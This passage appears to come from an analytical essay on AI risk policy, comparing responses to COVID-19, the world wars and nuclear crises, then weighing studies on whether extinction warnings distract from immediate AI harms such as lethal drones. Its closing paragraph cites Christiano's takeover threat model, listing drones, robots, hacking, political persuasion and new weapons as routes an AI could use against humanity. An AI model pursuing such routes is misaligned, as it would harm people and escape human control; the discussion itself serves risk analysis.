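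COVID-19, which caused between 15 and 35 million extra deaths, is a test of whether a catastrophe leads people to prevent another of the same kind. *If Anyone Builds It* points out that by August 2025 the world had still not banned research that makes viruses more dangerous, although many scientists thought a laboratory accident might have started the pandemic. The United States was moving to end public funding for such research, but there was almost no global coordination. The dispute over the origin of COVID-19 had also made the subject more partisan, which may have made a ban harder to achieve.

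After COVID-19, members of the World Health Organization adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025, but they left a central part, on sharing virus samples and vaccines, for later negotiation. The United States had already announced that it was leaving the organisation. COVID-19 therefore shows that millions of deaths don't guarantee a strong response. However, it is only one pandemic, and it killed about 0.2 to 0.4 percent of humanity, compared with 3.6 percent in the imagined war. A toll that much larger might have produced a different response.

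A drone war is also less closely related to an AI takeover than one pandemic is to the next. If governments didn't prepare well for a repeat of something they had just experienced, they would probably find it even harder to prepare for a related danger they had never seen.

After the First World War, governments restricted some weapons but not others. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited the use of poison gas, which had caused around 1 percent of the war's military deaths. In 1923, lawyers drafted rules against bombing civilians from the air, but no government adopted them, and bombing killed hundreds of thousands of civilians in the Second World War. The main powers didn't use gas against each other on the battlefield in that war, though fear of retaliation may explain this better than the treaty does. A horrifying war can therefore lead to real limits on a weapon that people remember,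 while a more dangerous one develops without limits.

The years after 1945 suggest that fear of a future war can do more to bring about arms limits than memory of a past one. The bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki led to a commission on atomic energy but no limits on nuclear weapons. The first important nuclear treaty, which banned most nuclear tests, came in 1963, less than a year after the Cuban Missile Crisis, in which neither side used a nuclear weapon. The crisis wasn't the only cause, since radioactive fallout from tests had worried the public for years and both sides already had large arsenals. But it frightened American and Soviet leaders, and their countries weren't recovering from a war with each other.

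None of these cases involved a technology that could act against all its owners, so we can't infer from them how people would respond to one. But they make it hard to believe that more deaths automatically lead to better precautions.

### Weapons now or extinction later?

Some people have the opposite worry, that talk of extinction draws attention away from AI that is already killing people. Jacobin makes this complaint in the introduction to its interview with Sparrow, published in September, when warnings of an AI apocalypse filled the news. It cites the three deaths in Zaporizhzhia and the software Israel used to select targets in Gaza. The complaint predates these events. *Big bang, low bar*, an article on how the public judges risk, quotes a 2023 Nature editorial that told people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today.

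A related charge is that warnings help the companies they are supposed to restrain. Lawfare uses the historian Lee Vinsel's term "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts an industry's grandest claims and so advertises its products' power. It says that OpenAI tried to benefit from the Hugging Face hack in this way, though it doesn't suggest that the company staged the hack. Whether AI companies profit from talk of extinction has no bearing on how likely extinction is.

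*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested the claim that such talk distracts people, using three experiments with 10,800 British and American participants. Some read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, others read about its immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read none. The headlines about existential threats made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but didn't consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In one experiment, people who read them rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the result narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests, and a larger experiment didn't replicate it.

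In every group, people considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones. But the experiments measured opinions just after people had read a few headlines, and the harms covered included bias, misinformation and job losses, but not weapons. The experiments also didn't measure how newspapers or parliaments divide their time. Talk of extinction could take up committee time that would have gone to autonomous weapons, even if it didn't change anyone's opinion of them.

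The experiments also don't settle whether concern about drones would crowd out concern about a takeover. People who campaign on AI risk might even do better by starting with harms closer to everyday life. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that messages about extinction haven't produced lasting public action, partly because people avoid thinking about death and can't relate the danger to themselves. They tested messages on 1,063 people and found that those about jobs, relationships or mental health raised concern more. Their results suggest that a danger people can picture, such as armed drones over their own city, could lead some of them to take AI more seriously in general.

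The two causes also overlap. Christiano lists drones and robots among the advantages AI systems would have in a conflict with humanity. A treaty that kept robotic forces small and required a reliable way to switch them off would protect people from both a drone war and one route to a takeover. It would not block the other routes he describes, which are hacking, political persuasion and new kinds of weapon.
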